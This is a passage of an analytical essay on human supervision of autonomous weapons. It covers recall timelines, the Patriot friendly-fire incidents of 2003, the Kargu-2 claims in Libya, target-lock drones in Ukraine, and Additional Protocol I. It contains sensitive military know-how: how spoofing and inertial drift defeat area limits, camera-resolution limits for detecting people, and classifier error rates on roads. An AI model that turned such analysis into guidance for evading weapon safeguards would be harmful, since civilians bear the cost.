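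Britain began sending Brimstone to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian crews have fired it from trucks. A truck crew many kilometres from a Russian column cannot point a laser at it, so the crew has to rely on the missile's radar unless a drone or a soldier nearer the front points one. It is unclear how often Ukrainian crews have relied on the radar, but the missile's original radar mode suits a war against columns of armour far better than it suited the war in Afghanistan.

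The current missile still allows both kinds of control. Its manufacturer offers laser guidance alone for static targets, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once (MBDA, 2025). An air force can therefore decide for each mission whether a person will pick the vehicle.

### Harop and Mini Harpy

IAI made a similar change to the Harpy. Its later Harop carries a camera and sends video to an operator, who picks a target and orders the dive. If someone appears in the video, the operator can break off the attack, and the aircraft climbs and resumes circling. The smaller Mini Harpy has both a camera and a seeker that can follow radar signals to their source. The operator can then check for a clinic or a family nearby before deciding whether to attack.

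An operator gives up less by breaking off an attack with a loitering munition than with a missile. If the crew steers a Brimstone into empty ground, the missile is lost, and the target may be gone by the time another aircraft arrives. A Harop that breaks off still has its warhead and its remaining fuel. An operator who expects another chance has less reason to go through with a doubtful attack.

A camera shows only part of the scene, and that part shrinks as the operator zooms in to identify the target. It doesn't show who is inside a building or a covered lorry. Supervision through a camera therefore works best for dangers that are visible from above and close to the target.

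### What it takes to call off an attack

A successful recall needs four things at once: a working link, a view of the area, an operator with time to look, and a safe place for the weapon to go. If each were available nine times in ten, independently of the others, a recall would succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

The link has to carry pictures to the operator and commands to the weapon. Even without jamming, hills or buildings may block it as the weapon descends, which is when the operator needs it most. The pictures have to show the approaches to the target as well as the target.

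The time an operator has to check each weapon depends on how many they have to watch. One person may be able to supervise a single Harop that circles for an hour, but nobody could follow twelve Brimstones that each search for six seconds. An operator supervising such a salvo after launch would have little more than a button that stops all the missiles.

An attack can be aborted safely only if the weapon has a safe place to come down, which is easy to overlook. A laser-guided missile will still hit something, so its crew should choose empty ground before firing, close enough for the missile to reach with a late turn. A dense town may have no such ground. Harop can climb away, but its fuel is limited, and it must eventually come down with a live warhead. If it destroys itself in the air, the fragments fall on whoever is below.

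Even when all four conditions are met, a recall can come too late. Suppose a loitering munition starts its dive two kilometres from the target and flies at 100 metres a second, so it hits after 20 seconds. The video takes one second to reach the operator, who needs four seconds to recognise a civilian and one more to press the abort button. The command takes another second to arrive, and the aircraft needs three seconds to pull clear. These numbers are illustrative.

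| Seconds before impact | Distance from target | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 m | The dive begins |
| 10 | 1,000 m | A civilian appears beside the target |
| 9 | 900 m | The civilian appears on the operator's screen |
| 5 | 500 m | The operator recognises a civilian |
| 4 | 400 m | The operator presses the abort button |
| 3 | 300 m | The aircraft receives the command and starts to pull out |
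| 0 | 0 m | The aircraft has just cleared the target |

A civilian who appears less than ten seconds before impact, in the second half of the dive, appears too late for the operator to recall the weapon. In ten seconds, someone on foot can walk about 15 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel about 140 metres. An operator who sees nobody beside the target ten seconds before impact therefore still has to consider who could get there before the weapon hits.

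Better communications would not help much, because most of the delay comes from the operator's reactions and the aircraft's turn. Removing both one-second communication delays would move the last moment to stop the attack from ten seconds before impact to eight. A supersonic missile would cover at least 3.4 kilometres in ten seconds, which could be a large part of its flight.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. A broken link or a distracted operator prevents the attack if the weapon needs a person's approval to strike, but allows it if the weapon strikes unless a person vetoes it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work either way, and its use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is one of the best-documented tests of human supervision in combat.

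### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot battery fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

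Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to handle each step. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident in Patriot after the war.

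By 2003 a Patriot battery was similar to the bounded weapons described so far, and people monitored it. It defended a fixed place and looked for objects whose flight matched its target profiles. It was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which, like the HARM, home in on radars.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado did not answer the Patriot battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a power fault that its crew did not know about. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

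The RAF's Board of Inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had completed their training, which focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

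Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time for the same incident at less than ten seconds, much shorter than the RAF board's one minute. The two times may start from different points. The board's figure is probably the better estimate of the time available, because the board drew on witness statements and shared information with the American investigators. Even so, a minute is very little time for a crew that needs information from somebody else.

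The Patriot crew had trouble getting information from outside their battery. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could see the Tornado on their screen, but the board thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

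American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board thought those rules were part of the cause because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

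Several of the board's other criticisms concern the limits set beforehand. Programmers had made the profile very broad by basing it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where they could fire. A narrower profile or a different route might have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had been no more vigilant.

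### The F/A-18, eleven days later

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until somebody had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre, told the batteries to ready their launchers. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. As the interceptor drew close, its seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

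US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Each group's report made the other groups more confident that the threat was real.

The two accounts disagree on whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley later led the Army's study of human performance in the two incidents, but the full reports of the boards of inquiry are classified, so outsiders cannot settle the question. More people were involved in the decision than in the Tornado case, but they did not prevent the mistake. If Central Command is right, agreement between the batteries made the mistake worse, whereas Hawley's account implies that the second check failed because the person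 giving the order did not understand what it would do.

The director could still abort the engagement after launch. An Army board thought the evidence available at the time was enough to justify doing so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command took no disciplinary action. The option to abort helps only if the operator sees a reason to use it, and the screens had shown a missile.

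### Rare errors and frequent aircraft

American Patriot batteries made eleven engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18% per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so there was one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. The second rate understates the risk to aircraft near a Patriot battery, because many of the aircraft never came near one. Even so, a system can correctly ignore almost every friendly aircraft and still be wrong in nearly one engagement out of five if enemy missiles are rare enough.

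The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. It found that Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for conditions with so many friendly flights and so few missiles. A crew in those conditions should be suspicious of an alarm, but years of training had taught Patriot crews to trust it.

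Operators also find it hard to stay suspicious. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has had little to do for most of a shift must understand a complicated situation almost immediately when something goes wrong. Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

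In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot crews had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. Operational tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify objects, but Hawley reports that this information was not included in the operators' training.

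### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, acted first. After the F/A-18 incident it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and required specific authorisation for every engagement.

The technical changes took longer. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalion command centres to higher headquarters, and software that was better at classifying and tracking objects. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements and also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. These corridors are a limit on area, and they protect aircraft even when operators are not paying attention.

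An Army board criticised training based on "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard." The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. But in 2017 he reported that the training was not much longer than before. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were also still too frequent in an earlier test he observed of new software and a new battalion command post.

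An official investigation published in December 2025 found similar weaknesses at sea. A year earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down, and had narrowly missed a second jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the incident preventable, although the ships had been under continuous threat from missiles and drones. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes it to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw what was about to happen too late for it to help.

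### Jamming, delay and the cost of waiting

A supervising operator can respond to events after launch, which a timer or a boundary cannot do. Limits set in advance make the operator's job easier. A small area and a narrow target profile leave fewer objects to judge, and a slow weapon leaves more time to judge them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a broad target profile, a crowded sky and at most a minute to decide.

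Armed forces object that supervision depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and that it takes time they may not have. Patriot's history supports the objection about time. Hawley writes that the Air Force's restriction in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can authorise a shot. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but the coalition could not have counted on that. Hawley also accepts that in a large missile attack, operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

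The objection is strongest for defensive weapons, since a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may lose the people it is there to protect. When a Harop's operator waits, the usual result is a missed target. A force could therefore set the Harop to break off whenever it loses its link, and accept that jamming will save some enemy radars. But a radar that survives may guide missiles at the force's own aircraft the next day. If the enemy can jam nearly every attack, as Russian and Ukrainian forces have often tried to do with each other's drones, commanders have a strong reason to let the weapon finish without an operator.

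## Small drones in Libya and Ukraine: limits in places where people live

Jamming cuts the link between a small drone and its operator so often that designers now build drones that can finish an attack without that link. The best-known claim that such drones have also chosen their own targets concerns Libya. In 2020, with Turkish help, forces of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord drove the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, back from Tripoli. A year later, the experts who monitor the UN arms embargo on Libya wrote that autonomous weapons had been used in the fighting.

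### Paragraph 63 and the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote in paragraph 63 of its report to the Security Council (S/2021/229) that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", with the Kargu-2 as its example, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers, as had other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

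Because of the word "or", the first statement would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every attack. The second describes the weapons' programming, not a strike in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target. The paragraph gives no date or place for any such strike, and no search area, time limit or type of target. A table elsewhere in the report dates the Panel's identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020 and of a Harpy to April 2020, but it lists arms transfers, not attacks.

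The Panel also did not establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", which in context refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprinted in its casebook, took the phrase to mean his soldiers. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) concludes that the report leaves open whether such weapons killed people. Utrecht University likewise notes that the wording does not specify which weapon caused any casualties.

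STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the company's drones attack autonomously and said an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a senior Turkish defence official also rejected the claim and said Turkey's procedure for giving the final order was unambiguous. Both men had an interest in denying it, and their account conflicts with STM's own marketing, which The Independent reports describes the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. KPBS (2021) also describes the Kargu as able to operate autonomously or manually.

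The denial and the marketing could both be accurate. Guleryuz's statement leaves unclear what the operator's button does. If pressing it approves a particular strike, a person has chosen the target. If it starts a search in which software chooses the target, pressing it only activates the weapon, and the Kargu-2 is then an autonomous weapon system.

### Drones that lock on to a target a person has chosen

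The evidence from Ukraine, where both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation, is much better, at least for a more modest kind of autonomy. Many Ukrainian drones have a function that crews call "target lock". According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, a person watching the drone's video picks a target and marks it for the camera and guidance software. The software keeps the marked object in view and corrects the drone's course, so the drone can reach the object even if jamming cuts the video or command link.

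Drones can also lose their links without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point the antenna away from the satellite. Other companies sell the function as an add-on. Dnes.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site that relays the same report, mentions the TFL-1, a module that fits various drones and is made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

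VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on Borysivka, a Russian-held village near the border. A reconnaissance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned barns at the edge of the village. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought the drones down. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a drone called Bumblebee. His navigator compared its video with a digital map and confirmed the barn, and Lipa locked on to it and handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact with both men as it neared the ground, but kept the barn in view and hit the outer wall. It is unclear whether the strike hurt any soldiers. According to the maker's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

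Russian drones and missiles can also lock on to a target and continue after losing their link, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons.

As long as a person picks the object, these drones are not autonomous weapon systems, for the same reason that a laser-guided Brimstone is not one. Someone has looked at the object the drone will hit, usually very shortly before impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds.

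But in that time the software is following a pattern in the picture, so if the lorry the crew marked passes behind trees and a bus comes out on the other side, the drone may follow the bus. If the link has gone, nobody can call off the drone when someone walks up to the target. A lock also keeps the drone on the object the crew chose but doesn't confirm what is inside it. At Borysivka the crew could see the barn, but they believed Russian soldiers were inside because of an earlier sighting.

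### Drones that search and choose for themselves

A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target is much harder to document. If it attacks a lorry, its video may look just like video from a drone that a person had locked on to that lorry, and its wreckage does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

On the Ukrainian side, an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and, if the link then fails, the drone can search for the target and identify it by itself. The same article quotes the view that artificial intelligence helps to select targets in nearly every published Ukrainian strike on distant Russian supply vehicles. "Helps to select" could mean anything from software that highlights lorries for a pilot to software that attacks one unprompted.

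The two are easily confused, as an article by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026) for Radio Svoboda shows. According to the headline, a drone found and hit its target "already without an operator", but the quotation beneath it describes only software that spots a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot has seen it, and puts a square around it. A pilot who then approves the target has still chosen it, although he may be relying heavily on the software. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the systems now in the field largely keep a person in control.

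Ukraine's account of Operation Spider's Web contains the clearest claim of autonomy beyond target lock. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and, by their count, hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine claims that some drones used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. If this is accurate, those drones came close to selecting targets within bounds. The bounds were good ones, because bombers parked on an air base are military objectives by nature and few civilians can walk in among them.

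The main evidence on the Russian side comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which reported in 2025 that a drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The Molfar Intelligence Institute also relies on Ukrainian intelligence when it reports drones and cruise missiles with this ability, although the same study elsewhere describes full autonomy as one step away. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) also treats full autonomy as something the two countries are racing towards. Examining a captured drone can reveal a processor and software capable of choosing targets, but it doesn't show that the drone has been used that way. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous.

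The evidence that both sides use target lock is therefore strong. Both have probably also tried letting drones choose targets within an area, but the public evidence does not show how often they have done so, or link any particular civilian death to such a choice.

Militaries have a clear reason to let drones choose their own targets, since such drones can hunt moving vehicles. Molfar points out that without this ability, long-range drones can be used only against fixed objects with known coordinates, unless the force has a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays. Molfar adds that even a 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. The figure is hypothetical, but the reasoning is worrying, because an attacker may accept losing 25 drones in 100 to mistakes, while people living in the area would face up to 25 strikes on the wrong targets.

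### Who still lives near the front

Many civilians live near the front in Ukraine. In October 2026, 60,000 civilians, almost 2,300 of them children, remained in the zone of active fighting in Donetsk region alone, according to Ukrinform's *На Донеччині у зоні активних бойових дій залишаються 60 000 цивільних* (2026). *Russian attacks put millions of Ukrainians at risk of displacement this winter* (Ivanyshyn, 2026) reports a UN estimate that about 1.56 million people had returned to frontline districts across the country after fleeing.

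UN monitors count civilians killed and injured by short-range drones. The figures below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Human Rights Mission* (2026), Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

| Period | Killed | Injured | Source |
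|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | Reuters |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | Frontliner |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

July's toll, about 26 people a day, was the highest for any month of the full-scale war.

People flew most of the drones behind these figures, so the figures are not evidence that limits set before launch have failed. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly drones* (2025) describes short-range drones as remote-controlled aircraft, most of which send live video to an operator. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) concluded that recurrent Russian drone attacks on civilians amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. Both sides deny targeting civilians.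 Human control protects civilians only if the operator is trying to spare them, and if the Commission is right, many of these victims died because an operator saw them and chose to attack.

The figures do show who is there for a drone to find. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* describes victims who were driving, cycling or walking. The head of the UN mission told reporters that others were collecting their pensions or working in their gardens (Denisova, 2026, *Civilian casualties double in Ukraine amid escalating short-range drone attacks, UN says*). In April 2026 drones hit a morning market in Nikopol, killing five people, and three days later hit a city bus, killing four, according to Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026). In December 2025 a drone hit volunteers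 evacuating residents from Kostiantynivka.

Areas empty unevenly as the front approaches, so an evacuation order is poor evidence that a village is empty. People aged 60 and over make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but accounted for more than 45% of the civilians killed in frontline areas in 2025. A woman who left Novyi Kavkaz, a village near Kramatorsk, told The Irish Times that mostly elderly people remain, some because they have nowhere to go and others because they have animals to look after (*'The war is getting nearer'*, 2026).

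Those who stay also change their habits. Bluewin's *UN* (2026) reports that farmers around Kushuhum used to harvest 30 hectares a day and now manage three to five because they fear drones. A survey would find such fields empty most of the time, but a drone searching them for several hours could still encounter a farmer who had waited for a quiet moment.

The casualty counts have gaps, particularly for people exposed to Ukrainian drones. In October 2026, UN monitors verified that all weapons combined had killed 12 civilians in Russian-occupied territory, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths. The monitors have no access there and could not check most of the claims.

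The monitors' October report also contains a rare example of circumstances changing while weapons remained active. During a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, they documented no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, but mines continued to cause them. Operators could stop flying drones when the fighting paused, but the mines stayed active. A drone already searching on its own without a link would also have stayed active until its battery ran out, because nobody could have called it off.

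### How a geographic limit fails

A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its position. Most drones do this using satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, and the receiver usually detects the loss. Spoofing, which means transmitting false satellite signals, is a greater threat to an area limit because the receiver calculates a wrong position and the drone uses it as if it were correct.

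Without satellite signals, a drone can fall back on inertial navigation. It starts from a known position and measures its own acceleration and rotation to calculate where it has gone. Each measurement has a small error, and the errors accumulate. SNU 84, a long-standing American military standard for aircraft inertial units, allows a drift of about 1.5 kilometres in the first hour.

The expert who spoke to UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error that endangers friendly troops or civilians. Suppose a drone with an inertial unit that just meets the standard makes that flight at 200 kilometres an hour to search a square four kilometres on a side. After an hour, it arrives 1.5 kilometres too far east. Six of the 16 square kilometres it searches (1.5 × 4) are then beyond the officer's eastern boundary. A village one kilometre beyond that boundary is half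 a kilometre inside the area the drone searches.

A software check at the boundary would not help, because it relies on the calculated position, which is inside the boundary. The officer could allow for the drift by moving each side of the square 1.5 kilometres inwards. That would leave a square one kilometre on a side, a sixteenth of the original area, and would protect the village only if the drift was no worse than expected.

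Small drones usually carry much cheaper sensors. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

*e* = ½*bt*².

With an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the drone would be 18 metres off after one minute, 450 metres after five and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The 0.01 figure is illustrative, and real drones drift for several other reasons too. But because the position error grows with the square of time, a limit on duration also helps to enforce a limit on area.

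A drone can correct the drift by using a camera to compare the ground below with stored satellite images, much as some Tomahawks did in the 1980s. The Molfar Intelligence Institute reports that this once required a unit of about 20 kilograms in a Russian cruise missile, and that a computer the size of a credit card can now do it. Russia uses such a module, called Susanin, in several drones. This method is probably the best answer to jamming, but snow, smoke and darkness can hide the landmarks, ploughed fields look alike, and shelling may have destroyed the buildings in the stored image.

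Even perfect navigation cannot correct a boundary that someone entered wrongly. Typing a latitude of 48.73 degrees instead of 48.37 moves the area about 40 kilometres north. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller changed the battery in his satellite navigation receiver, which then showed its own position instead of the target's. According to The Washington Post, the bomb he called in killed three American soldiers. Such errors are easier to prevent than drift or spoofing because a second person can catch them before launch by checking the coordinates against a map.

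### Lorries, tanks and people

Limits set in advance work well for weapons that target air-defence radars, because these radars are military by nature and emit a distinctive signal. Small drones in Ukraine mostly target vehicles and people, which are not inherently military and do not emit such a signal.

The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's software compares the camera image with preloaded examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. This can work reasonably well for tanks, because few other things on the road look like them. But Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a match may identify a tank's model without showing which army it belongs to.

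Ordinary vehicles are harder to identify as military targets. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya recorded a shipment of more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drives to Haftar's forces for conversion into gun trucks. A drone looking for his convoys might have had to distinguish those vehicles from the same model in a farmer's yard. A vehicle that troops use to carry ammunition, with no gun mounted on it, may look the same as the farmer's.

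Software that usually distinguishes military lorries from civilian ones can still do great harm where most lorries are civilian. Suppose a drone attacks every lorry its software classes as military, and the software correctly recognises 90% of military lorries but wrongly classes 10% of civilian lorries as military. The share of attacked lorries that are civilian then depends on how many of each kind use the road.

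| Civilian share of lorries on the road | Civilian share of lorries attacked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the drone attacks nine of the ten military lorries and nine of the 90 civilian ones. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the choice of area affects the risk to civilians. Mediocre software is fairly safe on a supply road that only the army uses, but even good software is dangerous on a road between two inhabited towns. The officer therefore needs to know the mix of traffic, which can change within hours when an evacuation begins.

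Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works least well when the targets are people, because the law does not classify people by appearance. A soldier who surrenders can no longer lawfully be attacked but still wears his uniform, and a farmer may wear an old army jacket and carry a spade that looks like a rifle from above. This is a large part of the case for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

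### Letting the camera stop the attack

The camera that guides a drone could also protect civilians, if onboard software called off the attack whenever it detected any. Unlike a recall link, this safeguard could not be cut by jamming, and it would be faster. In the earlier example of a diving loitering munition, the last chance to prevent a strike came ten seconds before impact, but the aircraft needed only three of those seconds to pull clear. Onboard software could eliminate most of the other seven seconds of delay.

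The first difficulty is seeing people soon enough. Suppose a drone's camera produces a picture 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At a distance *d*, the picture covers a width of 2*d* tan 30°, or about 1.15*d*. From 500 metres, each pixel covers 90 centimetres, so a person half a metre wide fills less than one pixel. From 100 metres, the person is about three pixels wide, but a drone diving at 30 metres a second is then only 3.3 seconds from impact, which is barely enough time to pull clear. A camera with four times as many pixels across would give the same detail from 400 metres, with 13 seconds left. Better cameras should therefore ease this problem, though they cost more and need more computing power.

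They will not help with people the camera cannot see, and they would not help a Harop's operator with them either. The passengers on the buses that drones have hit in Ukraine were mostly behind metal and glass.

The software would also have to decide who is a civilian, which brings back the problem of telling civilians from fighters. A simpler rule would stop the attack if anyone was visible. That could work for strikes on unoccupied equipment, such as a parked aircraft or an unattended radar. It would be useless against infantry, and it would stop attacks on most vehicles whenever the crew stood outside. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to keep someone in view, and the attacking side's commanders would want to switch the rule off if they noticed.

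Success in finding targets is no evidence that such a rule works. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that the LITAVR, a drone made by F-Drones, identifies a target and guides itself to the point of impact, and the maker of the TFL-1 makes a similar claim about tracking. A drone could do these things every time and still fail to detect anyone standing beside the target. The RAF's Brimstone trials are limited as evidence in the same way.

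A useful test would put dummies or volunteers near targets, some half hidden, in poor light and in winter clothing, and count how often an unarmed drone turned away in time. It would need many runs, because a drone that fails to stop one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of passing 30 trials in a row (0.9³⁰). Showing with similar confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. The results would apply only to the kinds of places and people tested.

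If a drone would have attacked anyway, adding a stop rule can only reduce the number of civilians it hits, which is a good reason to fit one even before such tests are complete. But commanders may rely on the rule to justify attacks they would otherwise have ruled out. If the software prevents four out of five strikes that would have harmed civilians, and a commander responds by sending drones over areas where such strikes are five times as likely, just as many civilians will be harmed as before.

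## What the law of attack asks of the person who launches

A commander who sends a drone over a road must follow the law of attack whether or not the drone can stop itself. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but the ICRC considers its main rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds every state.

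Suppose an officer activates a loitering munition at 14:00 and sets it to search ten kilometres of road behind enemy lines until 16:00. It carries one warhead and uses a camera to detect one type of armoured troop carrier. Nine kilometres of the road cross open fields and one passes through a hamlet. At 13:40 a reconnaissance drone detected two carriers on the road and no civilian traffic. Nobody will watch the road after that, and the munition has no recall link.

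### Article 51: a specific target

Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, nobody has directed it at a specific military objective, or the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. The officer has chosen a description rather than a particular vehicle, and that description would fit either carrier or a third one that nobody has seen.

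The United States, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), argued that commanders who have only a description of their targets can respect the principle of distinction if they intend to attack potential military objectives and the weapon selects those reliably. It gave the example of anti-tank mines, which armies lay without a particular tank in mind. The ICRC also allows for attacks of this kind, but it would call the launch indiscriminate if the officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles on the road to trigger a strike, or did not know what else could trigger one.

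Under both positions, the answer depends on the weapon's error rate and the traffic, but neither sets a numerical threshold. On the quiet road modelled earlier, with one civilian vehicle every five hours and one in ten resembling the target, the chance of a lookalike arriving within two hours was about 4%. The law does not specify whether an officer should "reasonably expect" something with a 4% chance.

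Article 51 also forbids bombarding several clearly separated military objectives in a town as if they were one. According to SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), it is unsettled whether this rule stops a user from sending one weapon against several distinct targets without authorising each strike. The officer in the example avoids that problem because the munition has only one warhead, but a commander who sent a swarm over a town would face it.

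### Article 52: the vehicle's status at the moment of the strike

Article 52 allows an object to be attacked only if it is a military objective. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ICRC holds that the user has to make sure both conditions will be met when the weapon strikes. An officer who launches a munition at 14:00 therefore has to judge whether a vehicle it may hit at 15:20 will meet both conditions at that time.

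This prediction is fairly safe for a troop carrier, because the ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers among military objectives by nature. It can still be wrong if the carrier has already burned out, since the wreck has the right shape but striking it would gain nothing and could hurt anyone stripping it for parts. The officer can reduce this risk by having the reconnaissance drone look for wrecks and excluding their locations from the search area.

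The ICRC is much more doubtful about objects that become targets through their use, purpose or location. It quotes an International Law Association study group's warning that classifying such objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

### Article 57: verifying the target and estimating the harm

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

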